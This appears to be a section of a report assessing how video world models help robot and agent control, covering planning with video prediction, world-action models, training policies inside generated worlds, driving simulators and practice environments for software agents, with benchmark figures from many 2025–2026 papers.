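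The team had fine-tuned the world model for the real arm on only ten recordings, all of failed attempts. A policy has little to learn from copying failures, but they still show a predictor how objects move, because a dropped can obeys the same physics as a well-placed one. The search also needed few candidates. With six, it scored 72% on tasks made up of several familiar parts, compared with 46% for an older planner that had 16 candidates and a perfect simulator. On entirely new tasks, the two scored about the same.

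Video prediction has also become faster. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that predicts video and robot actions together and needs only two noise-removal steps to produce a rough prediction of the outcome. A separate module scores the risk of each proposed action sequence in 32 milliseconds, and the robot backs away if the risk is too high. In new scenes of familiar tasks, the share of hazardous trials fell from 27.0% to 10.8%, with no loss of task success. The system checks one proposal at a time rather than searching many for the best, so it shows that fast prediction can help stop risky actions. It also weakens the argument that video prediction is too slow to be useful on a working robot.

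### Puzzles that video generators solve

In all of these systems, a program outside the video model organises the search, but video generators can also produce what looks like a plan without one. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and prompted it for a video of a red circle sliding along the white path to a green one, a task Google had not trained it for. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, Veo 3 got the red circle to the green one without crossing a wall at least once in 78% of mazes, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released months earlier.

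Veo 3's results on other puzzles were mixed. It was far better than Veo 2 at completing symmetrical patterns, although the wording of the prompt could change its success rate by 40 percentage points or more. It solved visual analogies based on colour or size, but did worse than chance when the answer required a reflection or rotation. It also failed to plan how to get a sofa through a small door.

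Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite prompts before they reach the video generator, and Wiedemer and colleagues suspect that the language model solved the Sudoku puzzles. It probably did not solve the mazes, because they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro by itself could not reliably find the route from the picture. The skill is not unique to Veo. In *Reasoning via Video* (2025), Sora 2 scored higher than Veo 3.1 for obeying the rules on all five types of maze puzzle tested.

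*Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) examined how the route forms as two openly available generators remove noise. In one of them, on small mazes, the movement visible after five of 40 noise-removal steps was already 93% similar to the movement in the finished video. The remaining steps mostly sharpened the picture. Starting from different random noise usually produced a different route, but adding noise back partway through mostly led to the same one. This looks more like a single guess than a search through possible routes.

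The guesses became unreliable once the route reached about 12 moves, so Newman and colleagues built a search around the generator. They began many videos, stopped each one early, and used a checker, given the positions of the goal and obstacles, to select the promising ones. They finished those videos and used the last frame as the starting point for the next stretch of maze. Success on long mazes rose from 7% to 67%. This procedure closely resembles the planning loop described above, but it uses whole video clips instead of arm movements.

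Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* that some search does happen inside the generator. In 72% of 200 examples, they saw several candidate solutions at once in the early steps of generation, such as two faint routes through a maze, and these later narrowed to one. Replacing the whole video with noise at one step cut the model's score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while replacing a single frame at every step lowered it much less.

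Neither observation is conclusive. Early in the process, the model's best estimate is roughly an average of the videos still possible, so overlapping routes would appear even if the model weren't comparing them. Wiping every frame also destroys far more information than wiping one, which the model can restore from the frames around it. The candidates made sense as solutions and were more common in a generator with extra training on reasoning problems than in ordinary ones, which is better evidence for Wang and colleagues. That training may also explain part of their disagreement with Newman and colleagues.

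On short mazes, a video generator plans in a limited sense, because its video contains a valid route that it was not given. The prompt supplies the goal, and the generator does not check its route. The 78% figure counts a maze as solved if a separate program finds at least one valid route among ten videos. The generator also gets no feedback from the world while it produces the video.

### Goal, search and prediction

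The same four jobs appear in every system, but different components do them.

| System | Goal | Proposed actions | Prediction | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Photographs from a person | Cross-entropy method | V-JEPA 2-AC | Distance from the photograph |
| Cosmos Policy, planning mode | Written instruction | Fine-tuned video model | Second copy of that model | The same second copy |
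| World Action Planner | Written instruction | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Video world model | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
| Veo 3 on mazes | Prompt | Veo 3 | Veo 3 | Separate path checker |

An assessor could examine World Action Planner's predictor on its own because it is a separate model. Cosmos Policy has no separate predictor, since its second copy predicts and scores in one network. What the assessor examines also depends on the definition of a world model. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, includes models of reward and of likely tasks, so an assessor using that definition would examine the scoring as well.

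In *WB-RSI* (2026), a humanoid robot's video world model stays frozen while another program proposes actions, drops those that match known failures and ranks the rest by predicted progress. Improving that program could make the robot more capable without changing the results of a test of the video model alone.

In their analysis of a single planning step, Zhang and colleagues set an upper limit on how far the action their planner chooses can fall short of the best one. In simplified form:

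shortfall ≲ gaps between candidates + proposal out of reach + evaluation error + world-model error + ranking error

The second term is zero if the first proposal is close enough for the later search to correct it. A better video model reduces only the fourth term. Perfect videos will not make up for bad rankings from Gemini, much as a perfect simulator could not make up for a poor score in Alrasheed and colleagues' planner.

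The predictor still has to be good enough to tell one action from another. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner nearby subgoals but an untrained predictor, it succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes. They also had a trained predictor choose among eight proposals from an existing robot policy, again with subgoals from an expert, and success rose from 65% to 77%. On tasks with room for improvement, the learned predictor produced 82% of the gain that the perfect simulator did. On tasks with new objects or movements, success stayed near zero with or without the predictor, because none of the policy's proposals were good.

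These comparisons measure the value of having a predictor at all. Measuring uplift, the gain over the best available alternative, requires comparing two predictors. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) does this by keeping the proposals and scoring fixed while replacing a baseline video world model with one trained to follow actions more faithfully. The replacement raised success by an average of 8.4 points on a two-armed robot's three-part clearing-up task, far less than the 55-point gap between World Action Planner and the same system without video. World Action Planner used a fine-tuned version of Wan, an openly available video generator, with only 1.3 billion parameters. So if a company kept a better video model to itself, robot builders would miss only its improvement over models like Wan and could still get much of the benefit of planning with video.

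## Can a video generator be turned into a robot controller?

Most of the planners described above keep the video model separate from the component that proposes actions. Engineers can also turn the generator itself into the controller, as Nvidia and Stanford did with Cosmos Policy. An assessor mainly needs to know how much of such a controller's skill comes from the generator and how hard the conversion is.

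### Recovering actions from a video

The older method adds a second model to the generator. UniPi, a 2023 system by Yilun Du and colleagues, generated a video of the task and then used an inverse dynamics model to recover the actions from it. Hou and colleagues count UniPi among the early designs in a field that has since combined prediction and control more tightly.

An inverse dynamics model receives the observations before and after a movement and estimates the actions in between. Suppose a generator is given the instruction "lift the cup" and produces a video in which the gripper slides 5 centimetres to the right and then closes. The inverse model infers "move right 5 centimetres" from the first stretch of frames and "close" from the next. It doesn't need the instruction, so it can learn from any recording that pairs video with motor commands, including failed attempts and aimless movement.

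In symbols, let V be the future video, A the actions, and c everything the robot has to go on now (recent frames, its own position and the instruction). Then

p(V, A | c) = p(V | c) × p(A | V, c)

The left side is the joint probability from which Hou and colleagues derived the four functions in the first section. The video generator supplies the first factor on the right, and the inverse dynamics model supplies the second.

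Under this division, the generator effectively decides what the robot will do. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulator in *OpenWAM*. They trained an inverse model on one set of tasks, froze it, and connected it to video models tuned for four new tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a frying pan on it. The combination succeeded in 84.0% of attempts. Tuning the whole controller for each task gave 93.0%, and tuning nothing gave 10.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tuned video models. However, those models came from controllers that had also trained on actions for the new tasks, so the experiment does not show that training on video alone would have been enough.

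The score also depended on the inverse model's training data and inputs. When the model learned only from successful demonstrations, the score was 21.5%. The team raised it to 84.0% by adding 32,000 simulated segments in which the robot departed from the demonstration, for instance by stopping, reversing or changing the timing of its grip. They also withheld the instruction and all earlier frames from the model. Including them lowered the score to 47.0%, perhaps because the model had learned to associate familiar instructions with familiar movements instead of using the video.

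Some groups still generate the video first. *From Video to Action*, by the robot maker 1X, describes a policy for the company's NEO humanoid that derives actions from generated video. 1X claims that the policy handles new objects and motions without pretraining on large-scale robot data. The main drawback is that a robot that must wait for a finished video reacts slowly.

### Training video and actions together

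A world-action model predicts future video and robot actions together, and usually starts from a pretrained video generator. The main alternative is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts from a model trained on images and text. Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines the two by the weights they start from. Both are policies and can look identical from the outside.

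Yu and colleagues built their world-action model from Wan2.2-5B, a five-billion-parameter version of the open Wan generator. They trained it further on 14,640 hours of robot and human video without action labels, and during this stage also made it causal, so that it generated video one short chunk at a time. They then attached a two-billion-parameter action network, whose initial layers were resized copies of the video network's layers, and trained the two networks together on demonstrations with recorded motor commands.

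The video and action networks exchange information through attention, the operation that lets a transformer use the other pieces of its input when it processes each one. Each network keeps its own weights, but the pieces from both go through the same attention step. The action network can therefore use the predicted frames of the fingers nearing the cup when it generates the command to close the fingers. It generates commands much as the video network generates frames, starting with 16 random commands and removing the noise in steps.

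Yu and colleagues compared four orders of generation on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They changed only the order and which predictions could influence each other.

| Order | How the model handles "lift the cup" | Average success on LIBERO (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Video and commands emerge from noise together, each influencing the other | 97.6% |
| Video then action | It finishes the video of the lift, then generates commands to match | 98.6% |
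| Action then video | It generates the commands, then a video of their result | 96.8% |
| Decoupled | It generates both at once, with no exchange between the predicted video and the predicted commands | 98.0% |

The order made little difference on these tasks. The decoupled version scored within a point of the best, even though its commands could not depend on the predicted video.

Other teams skip the separate action network. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) presents DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 generator with small additions for reading the robot's position and for encoding and decoding actions. It generates video and actions jointly, 1.6 seconds at a time. As the robot moves, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with real camera frames, so errors don't accumulate as they do in an ordinary rollout.

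### Results on real robots

| Controller | Test | Result | Best VLA in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 10 familiar tasks with new places and objects | 62.2% progress | 27.4% progress |
| DreamZero | 10 tasks absent from training | 39.5% progress | 16.3% progress |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 10 kinds of task without task-specific training | 58.5% success | 40.0% success |
| WAtcher | 5 tasks | 74.0% success | 59.5% success |
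| OpenWAM, video then action | 3 two-armed tasks, trained on each | 92.1% success | none tested |

DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of people remotely operating a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Ye and colleagues ran 80 trials of each model on each set of tasks. The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and shaking hands. The VLAs in the table had previously trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. VLAs without that earlier training scored close to zero after training on the same 500 hours.

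These figures measure progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, and success rates can be much lower. On a different robot, a single Franka arm, DreamZero made 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed 22.5% of them. The highest completion rate among the VLAs was 12.5%. DreamZero's advantage shrank when the team trained the models on particular jobs. It packed fruit much better than the VLAs but was about level with the best of them at folding shirts and clearing tables.

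Video Prediction Policy 2, by Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), beat the best rival, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5, by 18.5 points and did best in nine of the ten categories. The new controller had seen this type of robot in training, so the test covered new tasks rather than a new body. Guo and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, but it was a reasonable one because they fine-tuned the rivals on the data for that robot type from the new controller's training set.

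WAtcher, the system from the last section that backs away from risky actions, used that safety check in its real tests. Shan and colleagues built WAtcher by training a small video network to imitate a much larger video generator, an adapted Wan2.2-5B. The controller learned from the larger network but does not contain its weights, so an assessor who looked only for copies of those weights could miss the connection.

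OpenWAM's high score came from an easier kind of test, in which Yu and colleagues had 180 to 200 demonstrations of each task (toasting bread, finishing a small Rubik's cube and sorting cups). The result shows that the conversion can produce a competent robot, but it doesn't show that a video generator is the best starting point, because the comparison included no VLA.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks in simulation

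Standard LIBERO no longer separates the leading methods. OpenWAM's best average of 98.6% is barely above the 96.9% of π0.5, which has no video generator.

LIBERO-OOD is more revealing because it combines familiar objects, layouts and goals into new tasks. Guo and colleagues report that Cosmos Policy drops from 98.5% on the standard tasks to 10.5% on these, while π0.5, a good VLA, drops to 26.8%. Starting from a video generator therefore does not by itself make a controller flexible. Video Prediction Policy 2 scored 63.9%, slightly ahead of another method designed for this problem, which scored 59.4%.

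On RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded 32.3% of the time and π0.5 6.9%, both after training for the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 22.5%. It did much worse than Video Prediction Policy 2 on precise movements (4.0% against 35.2%) but much better on tasks with unfamiliar instructions (31.0% against 4.1%). For some jobs, the best available alternative against which assessors measure uplift may now be a general-purpose model rather than a VLA.

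### How much comes from the original generator?

A video generator could help a robot controller in several ways. Its pretrained weights might hold useful knowledge of how objects move. Continuing to predict video while learning actions might teach the controller more than learning actions alone. The controller might also benefit from generating a video each time it acts. An experiment that varies only one of these factors gives little evidence about the others.

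On LIBERO-Long, the set with the longest tasks, the video-then-action version of OpenWAM rose from 68.4% to 97.8% with extra robot-video training and a switch to causal prediction, two changes that the team did not test separately. Both versions started from Wan2.2-5B, so the gain does not measure what Wan contributed. The 68.4% doesn't measure it either, since that version also trained on demonstrations of the tasks.

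Guo and colleagues found that the unadapted generator was a poor guide for robots. They gave several video models 50 pictures with robot instructions, and an AI grader judged whether the resulting videos followed the instructions. Wan2.1 succeeded in 4% of cases, their adapted version in 90%, and Large Video Planner, another adaptation of Wan2.1, in 46%. The Kempner Institute's paper *Large Video Planner* nonetheless reports that robots following the model's video plans consistently outperformed leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks.

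The recipe also mattered for control. In the real-robot test that Video Prediction Policy 2 won with 58.5%, Guo and colleagues included a 14-billion-parameter Wan version of Fast-WAM, another world-action model. It scored 20.5%, half of π0.5's score. Both controllers were built on Wan, but one scored higher than π0.5, a VLA, and the other scored lower, so an assessor could not have judged how good either was from its generator alone.

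DreamZero provides better evidence that the generator matters. In shorter training runs on simple pick-and-place tasks, a version built on a 14-billion-parameter generator made 50% progress and one built on a 5-billion-parameter generator made 21%. VLAs of both sizes, trained on the same varied data, made none. Ye and colleagues also found that most of DreamZero's failures began in the video. If the model predicted a bad grasp, the robot carried it out. They conclude that a better video generator would directly produce a better robot. That is plausible, but a larger network might learn more from robot data regardless of its earlier training, and the VLAs lacked both pretrained video weights and training in video prediction.

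*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) describes an action policy that takes the internal features of a video generator as input. Training the generator further on video from the robot's domain improved control. The gain persisted when the improved weights stayed in the video model but disappeared when they were used only as starting weights for the action policy. In this system, at least, the controller kept relying on the video model and did not just benefit from better starting weights.

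A more direct test of video pretraining would train the same network twice on the same robot data, once from the generator's weights and once from random ones. The comparisons above all change something besides the starting weights. They support the view that video pretraining helps, particularly with varied data and new tasks, but an assessor couldn't use them to assign a percentage to the original generator.

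### Controllers that skip the video

*Fast-WAM* (2026) presents evidence that a robot controller doesn't need to generate video of the future before acting. Its controller learns to predict video during training but outputs actions directly at run time. In controlled comparisons, it remained competitive with versions that generated video first. Removing video prediction from training reduced performance much more than skipping video generation at run time. This suggests that video helps mainly through what the network learns from it. Shan and colleagues list several other controllers that learn from video but generate none at run time.

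*iWAM* (2026) limits that conclusion to familiar conditions. Fast-WAM matched a video-first controller on tasks like those in training but fell well behind on unseen tasks and in unseen environments. The pretrained video model could still handle the new settings, but a controller that used only the model's features of the current scene failed to turn that ability into good actions. This fits Fast-WAM's poor results on new tasks in Guo and colleagues' test. As a compromise, *iWAM* proposes training a component to supply the useful information about the future in a single pass, without generating the full video.

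A rough video may also be enough to control a robot. Video Prediction Policy 2 generates its prediction in one noise-removal step, which takes about 0.12 seconds. Ye and colleagues found that cutting DreamZero from four steps to one lowered its progress at clearing tables from 83% to 52%. Training it to choose actions from a still-noisy video raised this to 74%.

Like V-JEPA 2-AC, Fast-WAM produces no video when it runs, so evaluators who sort models by output could miss how much of Fast-WAM's ability comes from a video generator.

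### What the conversion costs

Yu and colleagues' extra video training took 14 days on 32 Nvidia B200 processors, or 10,752 processor-hours. At $5 per processor-hour, this would cost about $54,000. A university or a small company could afford that, although the figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and robots. About half of the video was synthetic, and much of the rest came from existing robot datasets. For the real tasks, the team recorded 580 demonstrations of 30 seconds each, less than five hours in total.

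DreamZero needed more robot data, but far less than its rivals had used. One operator working full time would need about three months to collect its 500 hours. Adapting the model to a different two-armed robot took only 30 minutes of data, after which it could pick up and place objects that were not in its training data. The new robot had similar grippers, so adapting the model to a very different robot might take much more data.

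Ye and colleagues also tried adding video with no action labels. DreamZero's progress on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people doing them, and to 55.4% with 20 minutes of video of another robot doing them. The margins of error were wide, roughly eight to ten points on each figure. If the effect replicates, people could teach such a controller new tasks by filming themselves, without operating the robot.

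A lack of expertise was probably a greater obstacle than a lack of computing power. Guo and colleagues had to caption clips in detail, cut them at the right moments and reconcile datasets that used different coordinates for the same leftward movement. DreamZero initially took 5.7 seconds to produce each short batch of actions. Many software and hardware improvements cut this to 0.15 seconds, but the model still needed two Nvidia GB200 data-centre processors to run at seven updates a second.

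Later users can avoid much of this work. Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights, and Guo and colleagues released theirs. A separate project also called *OpenWAM* (2026) published its weights, data recipes and tests. Hardware requirements are also falling. According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, a 16-billion-parameter controller based on its Cosmos 3 model runs on one workstation card, and a 4-billion-parameter version runs on a robot's onboard computer at 15 updates a second. Nvidia sells this hardware, but buyers can check these specifications.

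On September 30, 2026, Runway, a company known for creative video tools, introduced Praxis-1, a world-action model for controlling robots. Runway says it built the model from the video pretraining behind its general world models. Anyone may download the weights, use them commercially and fine-tune them for a new robot. Runway had already offered to license an earlier world model, GWM-1, as a base for customers' own controllers. The release page for Praxis-1 gives no success rates, so it is evidence of how easily people can obtain such a controller, not of how well it works.

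Building a world-action model requires the generator's weights, so a customer who can use the generator only through a website cannot convert it this way. The older two-stage method needs only the generator's videos, so someone with a good inverse dynamics model could in principle use a closed generator to direct a robot. Each action would still have to wait for the video.

### Long tasks still need a planner

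The conversion mainly produces skill at short physical tasks. DreamZero's visual memory covers about six seconds, and Ye and colleagues expect long tasks to require either a separate planner or a much longer memory. They also say DreamZero struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre accuracy, such as inserting a key.

Guo and colleagues tested the first of these remedies. A vision-language model watched the scene and chose the next subtask, and Video Prediction Policy 2 carried it out. The success rate rose from 27.6% to 57.6% on five groups of simulated tasks, and from zero to 38% at tic-tac-toe. Google's robot models divide the work in a similar way.

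## Can agents learn skills inside generated worlds?

A video world model can improve a robot's policy by giving it somewhere to practise, without becoming part of the robot. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations learns little about recovering from mistakes, because demonstrations contain few of them. Practice on a real robot would help, but it is slow, wears out the hardware, and requires someone to reset the scene after every failure. Programmers can build a simulator by hand, but they have to model each new object and room, whereas a video world model can start from a single picture of the scene.

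### How training in imagination works

Engineers call this method reinforcement learning in imagination. For a robot learning to lift a cup, it works as follows:

1. Engineers fit the world model to recordings of a robot at work, including its motor commands. As with the planners described earlier, the recordings should include failures.
2. The program picks a real camera frame, such as a cup on a table, as the starting point.
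3. The policy receives the frame and outputs a few commands. The world model generates the frames that would follow, and the policy responds to the last of them. The two take turns until the attempt ends.
4. A reward model scores the generated video, often with just 1 for success and 0 for failure.
5. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that actions from the better attempts become more likely.
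6. After many rounds of steps 2 to 5, engineers test the policy on the real robot. They can add recordings of these tests to the data for step 1 and start again.

The calculation in step 5 often compares attempts that began from the same frame. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, give attempt k the score

A_k = (r_k − μ) / σ

where r_k is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. (They also add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, the number they used, and lifts the cup in two. Then μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so each success scores 1.62 and each failure −0.54. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the policy learns nothing from that frame. The method therefore needs a policy that already succeeds now and then.

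The reward can come from different sources. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judge whether each generated video showed the task completed. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a video model that predicts success or failure along with the frames. More simply, *VLAW* (2026) searches the rollouts for successful attempts and uses those to improve the policy.

### What the finished policy keeps

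In most of these systems, the policy and the world model are separate networks. The world model supplies frames during training, but a camera supplies them on the real robot, so the robot no longer needs the world model.

This makes it hard to tell where the robot's skill came from. Training changes the policy's weights but not its architecture, inputs or outputs, and the trained policy generates no video and contains no copy of the generator. An assessor could measure how well the policy performs, but would struggle to determine whether it had practised in a generated world, a hand-built simulator or a real kitchen. The developer's training records would be much better evidence of where it practised. A controller converted from a video generator, like those in the last section, is usually easier to trace because it still contains the generator's adapted weights.

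### Minecraft from recordings alone

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, falls between these two cases. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tasked it with finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. An experienced human player needs about 20 minutes on average, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to gather wood, make better and better tools, and dig down to a diamond.

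The team first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They then added small networks that read the world model's internal features and output actions and expected rewards, and trained these to imitate the recordings. Finally, they froze the world model and let the policy practise in its rollouts. Information about the task could not flow back into the world model's predictions, because the model might then have learned to show a diamond whenever someone asked the agent for one.

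In the real game, the agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long. It succeeded much more often at earlier stages, making an iron pickaxe, the tool needed for diamonds, in 29% of episodes. A policy built from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model and trained on the same recordings made one in 11%. People supplied the overall plan by giving the agent a fixed sequence of subtasks leading to the diamond.

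Both the world model's features and the practice contributed to this result. A policy that used the features but only imitated the recordings did better than the Gemma policy. Practice inside the world model then made it faster and more reliable, with larger gains on harder items. The agents with and without practice started from the same network, so the difference between them shows the value of practice.

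Agents that practise in the real game can also find diamonds. OpenAI's earlier agent, VPT, did so after 194,000 hours of play, and Dreamer 3 after 1,400 hours with simplified controls. The generated world therefore replaced practice that was already possible. Minecraft takes little compute to run, and Hafner and colleagues ruled out practice in the real game because they wanted to imitate robot training, where a half-trained policy can be dangerous.

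A further experiment suggests that such world models may need few recordings labeled with actions. The team trained on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 of those hours. The model recovered 85% of the benefit of full action labels on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. If this holds for real-world footage, ordinary web video could supply most of the data needed to train a practice world.

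Once trained, the Dreamer 4 agent no longer generates rollouts, but its policy still uses features from the world model's network. The agent would not work without that network, so an assessor who inspected the agent would find the world model inside.

### What SIMA 2 learned in Genie 3

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, built from a small Gemini model, that operates 3D games with a virtual keyboard and mouse. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) first used Genie 3 only for testing. The team trained the agent entirely in research environments and commercial games, then placed it in photorealistic towns and landscapes that Genie 3 generated. The agent reached particular points of interest in a wide range of scenes. The team gave examples of this but no success rate.

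In a separate experiment, SIMA 2 trained inside Genie 3. The agent attempted tasks in generated urban scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A Gemini model scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the team trained the agent on the scored attempts. Scores rose on nearly all these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, set in natural landscapes where the agent had not trained.

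The 25 points are on Gemini's scoring scale and don't represent a 25-point rise in success rate. Gemini also supplied the training rewards, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini rewards, although the team had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences. All the tests took place in Genie 3, so they show transfer from one kind of generated world to another. The tasks were mainly navigation.

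The same training method also worked without a generated world. In ASKA, a commercial Viking game new to SIMA 2, the agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice, it passed all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with several hours' experience. Genie 3 adds an almost unlimited supply of realistic new scenes, but the team did not compare practice in its worlds with the same amount of practice in ordinary games. They called the Genie 3 result a "preliminary working example".

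### Robots that practised in video

Sharma and colleagues directly compared practice in a video world model with practice in a hand-built simulator. They began with a seven-billion-parameter policy that had learned from demonstrations on a WidowX robot arm. One copy practised in the video model and another in SIMPLER, a simulator designed to match this robot. A third imitated successful rollouts from the video model, without trial and error of its own. An automated test station then ran the policies on real arms, in repeated sets of ten trials per task.

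| Task on the real robot | Demonstrations only | Plus copied rollouts | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in video model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put aubergine in sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put aubergine in basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 29% | 29% | 45% | 68% |

The policy trained in the video model did better on three of the four tasks, and the one trained in SIMPLER did better on closing the drawer. SIMPLER had the advantage of digital copies of the test scenes, whereas the policy in the video model had not trained on the test tasks at all. The two columns differ in rewards as well as in the type of world, because the starting policy so rarely finished a task in SIMPLER that the team had to give credit for partial progress there.

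The computing requirements were modest, with a video model of 600 million parameters and one to two days of training on four Nvidia H200 processors. The team also trained the policy from a single picture of each test scene and its instruction. Success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 100%, but performance on other tasks generally got worse.

### How much a better world model adds

Two later experiments varied the quality of the world model, which comes closer to measuring uplift. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares WorldSync, a model trained to follow robot commands more faithfully, with the existing Ctrl-World. The comparison used the same starting policy and the same budgets for real data, generated rollouts and training. On four real tasks, the policies trained with WorldSync scored 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each figure comes from 25 trials,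 so the smallest lead amounts to three trials, but WorldSync led on all four tasks.

The policies in this experiment learned by copying selected rollouts, an approach that barely helped in Sharma and colleagues' test. In a simulated task, filters kept only 553 of WorldSync's first 3,000 rollouts and 452 of Ctrl-World's. Stricter selection and world models better fitted to the task may explain why copying worked here, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

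*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) addresses the related problem of generated videos that look right but get the decisive moment wrong, for example by showing a cup that jumps into the gripper before the fingers touch it. Such an error changes few pixels, so ordinary training barely penalises it. *GroundedDream* therefore adds a second network that compares whole generated rollouts with recordings of the same actions, using V-JEPA 2's abstract summaries of the videos instead of their pixels.

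Practising in the corrected model raised policies' success rate on four real-robot tasks by 20 percentage points. Practising in an uncorrected model raised it by only 8 points, even though that model's footage also looked realistic. In simulation, the method improved both VLAs and a world-action model, so a developer could use one video generator to build a robot's controller and another to train it.

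### Generated practice and real practice

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated experience with practice on a real robot. A robot arm practised five tasks, including insertion and assembly, and a person corrected it when necessary. In the version that combined the two, a video model slightly altered the commands from each real attempt and generated what would have happened. For instance, if the gripper had missed the cup, the model could show the result of closing it a centimetre further left.

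| Training method | Average success on five real tasks | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| Real practice with human corrections | 56% | 83 minutes |
| VLAW | 64% | not given |
| WMPO, another world-model method | 69% | 547 minutes |
| Real practice plus generated variations | 82% | 64 minutes |

The combination beat both real practice alone and the two methods that rely more heavily on the world model. It also cut training steps by 59%, although that figure excludes the work of generating the video. Insertion and assembly improved the most over real practice alone, by 32 points each, but assembly still succeeded only 42% of the time.

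Xue and colleagues balanced successful and failed examples in the generated data, and used less of it while the policy was still uncertain. The pretrained video model, a version of Nvidia's Cosmos, predicted their robot's scenes poorly at first. Human demonstrations improved its predictions only slightly, while recordings of the robot's own attempts, including its mistakes, improved them much more. Someone with a good general video generator but no robot would therefore lack important training data.

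*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised a policy's average score on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. π0.5, the VLA from the last section, scored 61.4%. The new policy started 18 points behind π0.5, so the extra training accounts for its final lead of almost 14 points. The comparison does not show whether putting the same effort into real practice would have achieved as much.

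Companies have made stronger claims. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that robots learned complex manipulation tasks "with zero real-world training data" and then worked reliably for hours. The technology came from SceniX, a simulation company that World Labs acquired in July 2026. The system captures a real task, including the robot, the objects and some demonstrations, rebuilds it as an interactive simulation, and trains the policy on thousands of variations. So even if the policy saw no real data directly, its training simulation was built from real data. The system also combines generated scenes with robotic simulation, so its results are weaker evidence of what a video model could do by itself.

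### Driving

Car companies have a use for generated worlds because the most important situations are rare and dangerous to stage. Replaying old footage is a limited substitute because the recorded traffic doesn't react if the car under test swerves.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model adapted from Genie 3. Unlike Genie 3, it generates lidar readings (distances measured with lasers) that match its camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, rearrange the traffic, or replay a real drive with different steering. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a truck facing the wrong way.

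According to Waymo, most simulators of this kind learn only from a company's own driving footage, while Genie 3's broader video training lets Waymo's simulator depict events its cars have never recorded. Waymo also says its simulator stays realistic on routes where simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene break down. This account of what a general video model adds is plausible, and it is unusually direct evidence that a developer values one for this purpose. However, Waymo did not publish a measured improvement in driving. It also did not distinguish between using the simulator for training and using it for testing, writing both that its cars master situations in simulation and that the simulations provide a more rigorous safety benchmark.

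*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning in a world model, a driving policy had fewer collisions and completed more scenarios than a leading alternative. The tests took place in simulation, so they do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to real roads.

The driver-assistance company comma has used the method in a product. It claims that *openpilot 0.11* is "the first robotics agent fully trained in a learned simulation". The company had trained its earlier models in conventional simulation since 2021. The release shows that at least one company trusts a generated world enough to train software for its customers' cars there.

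### Practice worlds for software agents

Autonomy evaluations mainly test work on computers, so generated worlds might matter more to autonomy risk if software agents could practise in them too. Yang argues that these agents should train in a realistic imitation of the computer and the internet, because an agent training on someone's live account could move their money or do something else it cannot undo. Yang also expects world models to help with machine-learning engineering, where a single action, such as training a model, can take hours or days. If a world model could quickly predict the result, the agent could practise far more often.

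That second use is directly relevant to the worry about AI systems speeding up AI research, but it has little to do with video, because the world model would need to predict test scores, error messages and costs. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly describes models that predict what a database or another program will return, so that agents that use such tools can train cheaply.

Visual models are more relevant to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) proposes image generators as world models for these agents. Given a screenshot of a travel site and a click on "Book", such a model would draw the next screen, but no booking would be made. Engineers have a much better alternative here than in robotics, because a website is already software. They can often run a copy, reset it in seconds and check its records to see whether the agent booked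 the right flight.

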